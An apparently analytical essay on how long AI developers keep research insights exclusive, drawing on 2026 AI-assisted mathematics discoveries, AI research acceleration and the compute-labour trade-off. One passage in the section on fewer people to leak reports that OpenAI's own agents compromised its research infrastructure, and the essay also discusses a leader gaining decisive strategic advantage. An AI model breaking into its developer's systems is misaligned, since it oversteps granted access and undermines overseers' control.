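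A method's advantage can be invisible in a small test if it grows with scale. In one comparison reported by Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 times to 26 times when compute rose thirtyfold, which means it grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new method's advantage grows at the same rate, and the method cuts the compute needed for the largest training runs by a factor of 20. In a test with a thousandth of the compute, the advantage would be only about 1.1 times, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. In a test with a ten-thousandth, the new method would look worse than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss important improvements for this reason.

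Of their two examples, the Chinchilla correction supports the warning better, because the right and wrong rules give almost the same results at the sizes that the 2020 study tested. The transformer already performed clearly better in small tests, so a developer with little compute could have discovered it but would have gained less from it.

Epoch AI also points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the scale of their experiments. The experiments didn't test improvements in training data either, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. A follower that lacks good data may need money and labour more than ideas to catch up.

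### When rivals can't afford the experiment

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and some have far more of it than others. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute can run just as many tests if it makes each one ten times smaller. That works for insights that help at any size, but if an insight only shows up in large tests, the company can run only a tenth as many.

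In the simple model of rediscovery, if a rival's chance of finding such an insight is proportional to the number of large tests it runs, its rate q falls from 0.5 a year to 0.05, and the average wait rises from two years to twenty. Merton's condition that the necessary tools have accumulated then holds for perhaps three or four companies, and the others are hardly rivals for that insight.

Twenty years is far too long, because the smaller company's compute grows too. If it grows fivefold a year, the company would reach the leader's present scale in log(10) / log(5) = 1.4 years and could then run the same tests. A tenfold compute gap probably delays rediscovery by a year or two, and only the leader's progress in the meantime could extend the delay.

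Having little compute may help developers find new ideas in some ways. Epoch AI notes that companies with little compute have a strong reason to look for methods that save it, and can try risky designs because they lose less when a run fails. But OpenAI and Google made most of the breakthroughs that Epoch AI considers most important, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

Limited training compute also reduces the value of a leak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which a better algorithm improves a model only up to the limit set by the developer's training compute.

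### What happens as companies publish less

Much of this evidence comes from a period when developers disclosed more. In a commentary on the 2026 AI Index, Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. It also reports that major developers have continued to disclose less about training data and model size.

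This makes the estimates less reliable and may also change what they measure. Anyone who repeats Mertens and colleagues' analysis will have to guess the compute of more models, and any error in a guess will appear as an advantage or disadvantage of the developer. Their data also stop in March 2025, so the 14% to 18% would be too low for today if companies have since become better at keeping their insights exclusive.

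Less publishing should slow both spillover and rediscovery. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that developers with little compute would then take longer to reach any given level of ability, but would still reach it as long as the field as a whole kept sharing some progress. The capability gaps haven't clearly widened so far. Followers could be losing access to the leaders' methods and making up for it by training on the outputs of the leaders' models. In that case, the gaps would widen only once the leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

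## Do AI systems that do research make the same discoveries?

We can't tell from the gaps between companies' models whether a follower rediscovered an idea or picked it up from the leader. This is easier to judge in mathematics, because mathematicians date their results and can compare the arguments. In 2026 AI systems solved many well-known open problems, and several times two teams reached the same result within hours or weeks of each other.

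### One talk, one model, two proofs

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop someone who intercepts an encrypted message from making two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Nobody knew whether an efficient scheme could do this without relying on unproved assumptions. Two papers submitted on 23 July 2026 proved that one could, for a message of a single bit. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of the University of California, submitted the first, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted the second 3 hours and 18 minutes later.

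Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released, and credited it with the core ideas, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Sahai and Ragavan had heard the same talk about the problem earlier that month. Ragavan ran the model for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA in which models propose solutions and criticise them. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* confirms that neither team knew of the other. They found out because Ragavan sent his proof to a friend who was Ananth's student.

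Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, but this time he solved it in about two weeks. The three-hour gap is partly luck, but two teams that hear a question in the same month and give it to the same new model will probably finish at about the same time. Ananth wasn't surprised, since anyone could have used the model.

The teams had no contact, but they shared almost everything else, including a published starting point. Ananth's system first proposed essentially the same scheme that Anne Broadbent and her colleagues had published earlier in the year, and the new part was the proof that it was secure. Rival AI companies mostly rely on their own models, so their research would probably overlap less than it did in this case.

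### Problems that a second model solved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model used number systems with more symmetries than the one behind Erdős's grid. Number theorists knew these tools well, but few expected them to matter for this problem.

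Soon afterwards Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that one of Anthropic's models had also solved the problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as saying that the model worked on its own from a generic prompt, without internet access. So it couldn't look up OpenAI's proof, but Alpöge already knew that a model could solve the problem.

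By 1 August OpenAI had announced ten more results, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They ranged across sphere packing, group theory, quantum games and other subjects. OpenAI said that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes this as the cost of each problem, though OpenAI's wording reads more like a total. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said only that there had been other major ones.

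Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Fable, an Anthropic model that was already public. Within 24 hours he reported that it had solved five, again with a generic prompt and no internet. The two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, a conjecture by Eugène Ehrhart about the volume of certain shapes. thezvi adds that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved a sixth result, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat windows. Non-sofic groups are groups that permutations of finite sets can't approximate.

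Alpöge had a list of problems that he knew a model could solve, while OpenAI had to find out which ones those were. This weakens some commentators' conclusion that Astra was no great advance. Suppose that there are 200 famous problems, that a model can solve ten of them, and that each attempt costs $200. Trying them all costs $40,000, while trying only the right ten costs $2,000. The list saves 95%, but a large company can easily afford the full search. The main thing missing was probably someone willing to ask the models about all of the problems.

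The first solution to one of the ten may not have been independent either. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, reports that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe their ChatGPT conversations about soficity contributed to Astra's proof. If they are right, OpenAI's result drew partly on its users' work. That would be hard for them to show, because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data.

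### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. The official problem has four versions. Two are claims that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force. The other two are claims that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

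Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found how to cause a breakdown by building up such a force in infinitely many layers. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but their force wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their method with Alpöge, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 22 August 2026 they had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had checked it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and kept it quiet while they tried to make it readable.

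OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's version of what happened next. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They set a new internal model, much stronger than Astra, to work on all the Clay problems that were still open. Separate groups of agents received the different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. About 100 agents took some 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force.

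OpenAI then moved its agents to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a breakdown can happen with a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Buckmaster published the Euler proof late on 7 September, with a statement about OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI announced its own proof the next day. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he alleged that OpenAI had turned to the forcing method after hearing about his work with Alpöge. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts the two had been putting into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He wrote that staff told him the model didn't look up user data, but that he got no answer about training. He said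 he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and wasn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. Its announcement said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough in August, but not the earlier part of their project, which had lasted about a year.

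Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour about the pair, but they disagree about whether anything more than the rumour reached OpenAI. OpenAI's Euler proof is some evidence for its account, because it settles a harder version of the problem than the pair had, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics work, said it used totally different means. But its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

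Buckmaster found this suspicious, since hardly anyone else was using that method. But the outside force is part of the official problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, which OpenAI's agents could have read in their stored copy of the internet. A strong model could have taken the method from there, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Clay problem was also false, but it was enough for OpenAI to launch a search that succeeded within days. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort on a problem, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. Similarly, a rumour that an AI developer has secretly made a breakthrough may be enough to make its rivals look for one, even if the rumour gets the details wrong.

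Alpöge and Buckmaster later went beyond OpenAI's result. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the pair had used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Many specialists had considered this the real question and the force something of a loophole. The pair also used a different method, computing an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it.

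With a third mathematician, Matei Coiculescu, the pair also proved that the Euler equations break down without a force. This is the only result in the dispute that both sides reached, about 11 weeks apart. When the pair proved it, they already knew from OpenAI's announcement that it was true.

### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. The generalised version extends the conjecture to a larger family of functions. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved both, the second for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. The Chinese outlet 大皖新闻 reported in *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) that they took under six weeks. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long.

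A few hours later Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis for an even wider family. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil describes it as entirely human work. Masullo had spent 12 years on it, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been checking the draft for months and thought it looked good. The plan had been to spend another year polishing it before announcing it.

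Within eight hours, someone had used AI to find an error in the proof. IANS (2026) reports that several mathematicians found problems using different models, and that Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof.

The two arguments have little in common. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains that Masullo started from a formula Alain Connes published in 1998, which relates primes to zeros but works only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend it to all primes by measuring functions so coarsely that only zeros near the line would count. Alpöge's proof adapts a method used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern number theory.

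This is a multiple discovery only if Masullo can repair the errors in his draft. If he can't, the hypothesis has had one discoverer so far, and Masullo will have spent 12 years on it without reaching a proof. If he can, it is a very clear case of multiple discovery, since the two sides used different methods and there is no sign that either knew of the other's work.

The draft and Alpöge's announcement share a date only because Vakil posted the draft in response to the announcement. Conrad was reading the draft before Alpöge and Claude began. If it is essentially right, Masullo had the result first, shared it with only a few people, and within months was no longer the only one to have it. If Vakil had not quickly decided to post the draft, historians might have recorded Alpöge and Claude as the only discoverers and Masullo as someone they had beaten to the result.

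Others were also getting close. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they could lie.

### Did the results come within reach, or are the models alike?

| Result | First found | Found again | What the second team knew | Same argument? |
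|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclonable encryption | Ananth and Sahai, 23 July | Ragavan, 3 hours later | The question; it used the same model | Unclear |
| Unit distances | OpenAI, May | Anthropic's model, soon after | That the conjecture was false | Unclear |
| Ehrhart's conjecture | Astra, by 1 August | Fable, within 24 hours of trying | That a model had solved it | Yes |
| Four others of the ten | Astra, by 1 August | Fable, within 24 hours of trying | That a model had solved them | No |
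| Euler without a force | OpenAI, early September | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, by 20 November | That it was true | Unclear |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, with a force, 5 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, without one, by 20 November | OpenAI's weaker result | No |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude, November | Masullo, if his draft holds | Apparently nothing | No |

One explanation for so many duplicates is that a backlog of results had built up before any tool was good enough to prove them. Mathematicians had already published most of what the proofs needed, but nobody had the time or breadth of knowledge to combine it. Once several companies had models that could, they all started on the same backlog. thezvi calls this an overhang.

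The experience of theoretical computer scientist Henry Yuen fits this explanation. In 2016 he proved a weaker form of one of the ten results. About a month before OpenAI's announcement, he gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which helped little. Then Astra proved the full result, starting from where his paper left off, and Fable proved it by a different argument. This was one person's attempt with one older model, but it suggests that AI systems became able to solve the problem over a short period.

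Duplicates would then come in bursts after each improvement in the models and become rarer as the backlog shrinks. In the same passage, Tao compares solving open problems with AI to mining a non-renewable resource.

The other explanation is that models are similar enough to have the same ideas. Companies train them on much of the same text and, to some extent, on each other's output. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one set of exam questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models made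 more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

The 2026 results fit the first explanation better. If Astra and Fable had followed the same line of thought, they should have found the same argument more than once in five attempts. But five problems is a tiny sample, and we have only Alpöge's brief remark about how the arguments compare. The models in Echo's test also found some of the same software flaws, but far from all.

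A proof search can also hide similarity between models, because two models could share their first hundred ideas and still succeed with different later ones. A model asked for one metaphor gives the most obvious one. OpenAI told its groups of agents to try a variety of approaches and collected millions of messages from them, so the search went beyond the obvious ideas.

The two explanations would be easier to separate if companies published their failures. Suppose two models each try the same 100 open problems and each solves ten. If their successes were unrelated, they would have about one solved problem in common. If they had nine in common but proved them differently, those problems were probably the easy ones. If the proofs also matched, similarity between the models would be a more plausible explanation. Alpöge's test can't settle this, because he tried only problems that Astra had already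 solved.

Shared failures matter even more to a developer with a secret insight, because if all its rivals' models miss that insight, the developer could remain the only one to have it for a long time. A list of solved problems leaves out these shared failures.

### How far proofs resemble AI insights

A list of unsolved problems gives a mathematician precise questions and often a good idea of which ones matter. An AI researcher knows the goal, such as cheaper training, but usually has to think of the question too. Before the Chinchilla result, nobody had posed whether to use more of the computing budget on text as an open problem. Public-key encryption was similar, in that outsiders quickly found a solution once they had the question.

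The second difference is how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an idea is right. OpenAI says mathematics is a good test of reasoning partly because proofs can be checked. Astra took 17 hours to write the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and verify it. Others took about a day to check Alpöge's 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists four separate computer checks that finished without errors on 21 November. An agent that has a wrong idea about a theorem wastes only the computing it used to write the text.

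No one knows whether a training method works until they run it. If each test cost $20,000 in computing power, trying 10,000 ideas would cost $200 million, whereas running OpenAI's 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes cost a few million dollars in total. Smaller tests cost less but may miss a method that helps only at large scale.

thezvi makes the opposite point, that a great deal of AI research does have a clear test, since someone who speeds up a program can measure that it runs faster. This is right for many improvements to code, and for these the mathematical cases may be a good guide. It is less true of methods whose benefit appears only after a long training run.

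Similarity between models matters more when tests are expensive than it does in mathematics, because a company can try only the ideas that its models rank highest. Suppose that two companies can each test 20 ideas out of 1,000. If their choices are unrelated, the second company has a 2% chance of testing any given idea that the first one tested, but if their models agree on 12 of the 20, the chance is 60%. An idea that both models rank 500th will go untested at both companies, however good it is. So AI systems could help rivals duplicate obvious insights faster without helping them much with strange ones.

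Mathematics is also unusually public. Companies announce proofs within days because the proofs advertise their models, and rivals learn from each announcement that a problem is solvable. In most rows of the table, the second team knew this about the problem it was working on. But a developer that finds a better training method has good reason to say nothing, so its rivals might not hear even a rumour.

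AI insights are in one respect easier to duplicate than mathematical results, because a rival AI company only needs to find something that works as well, while a rival mathematician has to prove the same theorem.

Developers can rerun an AI system's search from the same starting point, which nobody could do with Newton or Darwin. OpenAI did this with the unit-distance problem. After checking the proof, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. A developer could test a secret insight in a similar way, by giving a model trained before the discovery the published literature and an experiment budget like a rival's, then counting how often it finds the insight. If the model found it in eight runs out of ten, the developer should not expect to keep it secret for long. The test would be expensive if each run needs large experiments, and it would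 mislead if rivals' models tend to find different ideas from the developer's own.

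## Would superintelligent research shorten or lengthen the time rivals need?

Superintelligent research is research done by AI systems that are much better than the best human researchers. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress keeps getting faster because AI systems improve their own software, even without additional computing hardware. This definition follows Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation, thinks an explosion could begin once AI systems can do every part of AI research without human help.

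No company has reached superintelligent research, but AI already speeds up AI research, and the size of the speed-up affects how long secrets last.

### How much faster is AI research already?

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and they tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

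Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure could mean that rivals have sped up less than Anthropic, or that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with them, which would look like acceleration in its own results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more experiment compute for them to use, and Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The estimate uses a formula from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

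software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a claim that AI had quadrupled the productivity of Anthropic's staff, meaning that it was as useful as having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

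OpenAI has sped up as well. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of their own, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). By the autumn, the agents could finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

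People at OpenAI still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. So AI has so far mostly added labour for testing ideas. That should already make insights that are easy to state but slow to test easier to rediscover than they were a year ago, but it is less clear whether insights that are hard to think of have become easier to find.

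*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast extends one company's trend by a year, so it could easily be wrong.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore seems to think it knows something useful that its rivals don't. If this includes how to get good research out of AI systems, it is especially valuable, because it helps the company find more insights that its rivals lack.

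### Equal and unequal speed

In the simple model of rediscovery, if a leader finds 12 insights a year and rivals rediscover each at a rate of 2 a year, then on average each insight stays exclusive for six months and the leader holds six exclusive insights at a time. If AI makes research ten times faster, the effect on these figures depends on whose research speeds up.

| Whose research speeds up | Leader finds per year | Rediscovery rate per year | Exclusive insights held | Each lasts |
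|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 12 | 2 | 6 | 6 months |
| Everyone's, tenfold | 120 | 20 | 6 | 18 days |
| Leader's tenfold, rivals' fivefold | 120 | 10 | 12 | 5 weeks |
| Leader's only, tenfold | 120 | 2 | 60 | 6 months |

How long a secret lasts depends only on how fast rivals work, while the number of secrets the leader holds depends on how much faster the leader works than they do.

If 12 insights together cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three, six would cut it by a factor of 1.7 and 60 by a factor of 3^5, or about 240. A leader would be in a very different position if it alone had fast research than if its rivals had it too.

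When everyone speeds up, the leader keeps the same lead in efficiency but loses each secret in 18 days. Whether that is worse depends on how it would use the time. A developer that needs six months to test a model's safety would have lost almost all of its margin. If AI systems also did the safety research ten times faster, 18 days would be enough for the same work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, though it adds that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Some safety work, such as watching how a model behaves in use, takes time however fast the researchers are.

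The leader's stock of secret insights would grow gradually from six towards 60, reaching about 27 after three months, 40 after six months and 53 after a year. If its rivals got the same tenfold speed-up after six months, that stock would fall from 40 to about 12 within a month and 7 within two. The leader would therefore keep a large stock of secrets for only slightly longer than its monopoly on fast research lasted.

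We can put METR's figure into the same model. If Anthropic has doubled its speed and its rivals haven't, it should end up with 12 exclusive insights instead of six. If they have all doubled their speed, it should still have six, and each stays exclusive for three months.

### The case for shorter lags

Rivals would have far more researchers. Forethought expects that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, it will be possible to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Merton worried that a discovery might not happen if too few people worked on the problem, but that would be much less of a concern if each of a handful of companies could assign a thousand researchers to every open question.

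Copies of one model tend to try the same things and have to wait for the same experiments, so a thousand copies would make less progress than a thousand independent researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this by making progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times the effort would give only ten times the progress. The leader would have the extra researchers too, so more searching on all sides would shorten how long each idea stays secret without reducing the number of secrets the leader holds.

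Rival companies' AI researchers might also think more alike than their human researchers do, and so test the same ideas first. But similar models overlook the same things, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models that solved the same mathematical problems in 2026 mostly found different proofs. Models may also grow less alike if each company trains its next one on its own agents' unpublished experiments, because the companies' models would then have less and less experience in common.

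Lags could also be shorter because many insights may come within reach at once, as seems to have happened in mathematics. AI research probably has a backlog too, of published ideas that nobody has had time to test or combine. Every company with a good enough model could work through it, and rivals would soon find most of what any one of them discovered.

The problem with this argument is that the companies won't all get a good enough model on the same day. Suppose that 100 insights come within reach at a certain level of ability, that a company at that level needs a month to find them all, and that the leader reaches it four months before anyone else. The leader then has all 100 to itself for three months, before its rivals find them over the next month or so. A backlog of insights therefore gives the leader a large but short lead. After that, only the insights that such models find hard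 are left, and a lead based on those should last longer.

Finally, rivals will soon have good automated researchers too. Most estimates put followers' models three to eight months behind the leaders', and a follower that can't yet build an automated researcher may be able to pay to use one that the leader sells.

However, the leader could keep its best model to itself, leaving a follower's researchers to work with something like the leader's tools of several months ago. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

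How much older tools slow a follower down depends on how quickly the tools improve. If research speed doubles every year and the follower's tools are six months old, the leader does research 1.4 times as fast as the follower and holds about eight exclusive insights instead of six. If research speed rises tenfold every year, the same lag makes the leader 3.2 times as fast, and it holds about 19.

### The case for longer lags

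The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Dario Amodei, quoted by Whitfill and Wu, made a similar argument in 2025, writing that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The leader would use its better models to do better research, and so build even better models.

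Compounding of this kind makes a lead more valuable, but it doesn't by itself make rivals take longer. Suppose a developer's research speed doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, and a rival goes through the same process starting a month later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
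| 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 times |
| 11 | 12 | 6 | 2 times |
| 11.5 | 24 | 8 | 3 times |

In this example, the rival makes every discovery one month after the leader. Yet the leader's speed advantage grows from 10% to threefold, and would keep growing until something stopped the doublings, which in theory would reach infinite speed in the twelfth month. The leader can therefore pull away even though its rivals take no longer to find the same ideas.

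To make the lag itself longer, the leader would have to use its advantage to slow its rivals down or to gain something they can't match. It might buy most of the available chips, hire its rivals' staff, or persuade a government to restrict them. It would also have to act during the short time when its advantage is large.

The size of the lead at the start of such a process matters a great deal. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of his chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) observed that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project would then reach the crossover with only a modest lead.

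In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would still leave a project with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. AI budgets have since grown so much that the arithmetic supports Bostrom's view more than it did in 2014. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold rise in productivity to produce as much.

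#### Hoarding

Lags could also grow because new insights build on earlier ones that the leader never published. Kokotajlo's original argument about gradual AI progress was that a leading project could hoard its innovations while still using everyone else's. In the simple model, a rival that has to find three secret insights in order takes six years on average, compared with two years for one insight.

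Critics replied that a project that sells nothing has less money than its competitors, so it falls behind in computing power and everything else money buys. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only in the long run, since investors have funded unprofitable AI projects for years. But if AI made the economy grow very fast, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. A project can probably avoid most of this problem by selling access to its models while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.

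Keeping insights secret gives the leader less of an advantage when its rivals do the same. The argument assumed that the leader could draw on a large body of open research, but the leading AI companies now publish much less than they used to. If each company has its own chain of secret insights, it can't build on the others' chains. And if rivals' research runs ten times faster, the six years they would need to find a chain of three insights shrink to about seven months.

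#### Fewer people to leak

When AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the details. Staff who change jobs could take less knowledge with them, and less would spread through gossip. An insight that consisted of thousands of small changes might be too much for any one person to remember.

This affects only spillover, so it matters mainly for insights that rivals would find hard to discover on their own. For now, the people at OpenAI who set priorities and judge results know the main ideas, which are often the easiest part to pass on.

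Using AI systems as researchers also creates security risks. A thief who copied the model and the notes kept by thousands of agents would get every secret at once, without recruiting anyone. OpenAI reports that on 20 July 2026, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. OpenAI doesn't describe any secrets reaching a rival, but a system that can break into its developer's infrastructure might also send secrets out.

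#### Insights beyond the rivals' reach

Some ideas may be too difficult for a weaker system to find, no matter how long it searches or how many copies of it run. Rivals wouldn't rediscover such an idea until they had a better model.

Henry Yuen's problem is a small example of one that needed a stronger model. GPT-5.5 couldn't solve it, but Astra did a month later. Fable solved it too, which is evidence against long lags. A rival with a strong enough model may find the same insight almost immediately. If rivals need six months to match the leader's model and then 18 days to find the insight, the lag is about six and a half months. Most of that would be a lag in general ability, which rivals could shorten with more chips and more training as well as with ideas.

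The arguments for shorter lags seem stronger to me when companies' models are about equally good, and the arguments for longer lags seem stronger once one company's models are clearly better.

 The evidence on experiment compute bears on how likely it is that one company will pull ahead in this way.

### Does experiment compute hold everyone back?

If a company suddenly had a hundred times as much research labour and no more chips, its progress might rise a lot or hardly at all, depending on how well labour can stand in for experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the relationship with a formula that economists often use:

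F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. A high σ means that the two inputs replace each other easily, and a σ below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour alone has these effects:

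| σ | Research effort rises |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| near 0 | hardly at all |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace people.

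The other version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments have become more expensive because the largest models have grown so much. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

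It is hard to choose between the two estimates. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations, and neither covers a time when AI did much of the research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, at least, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

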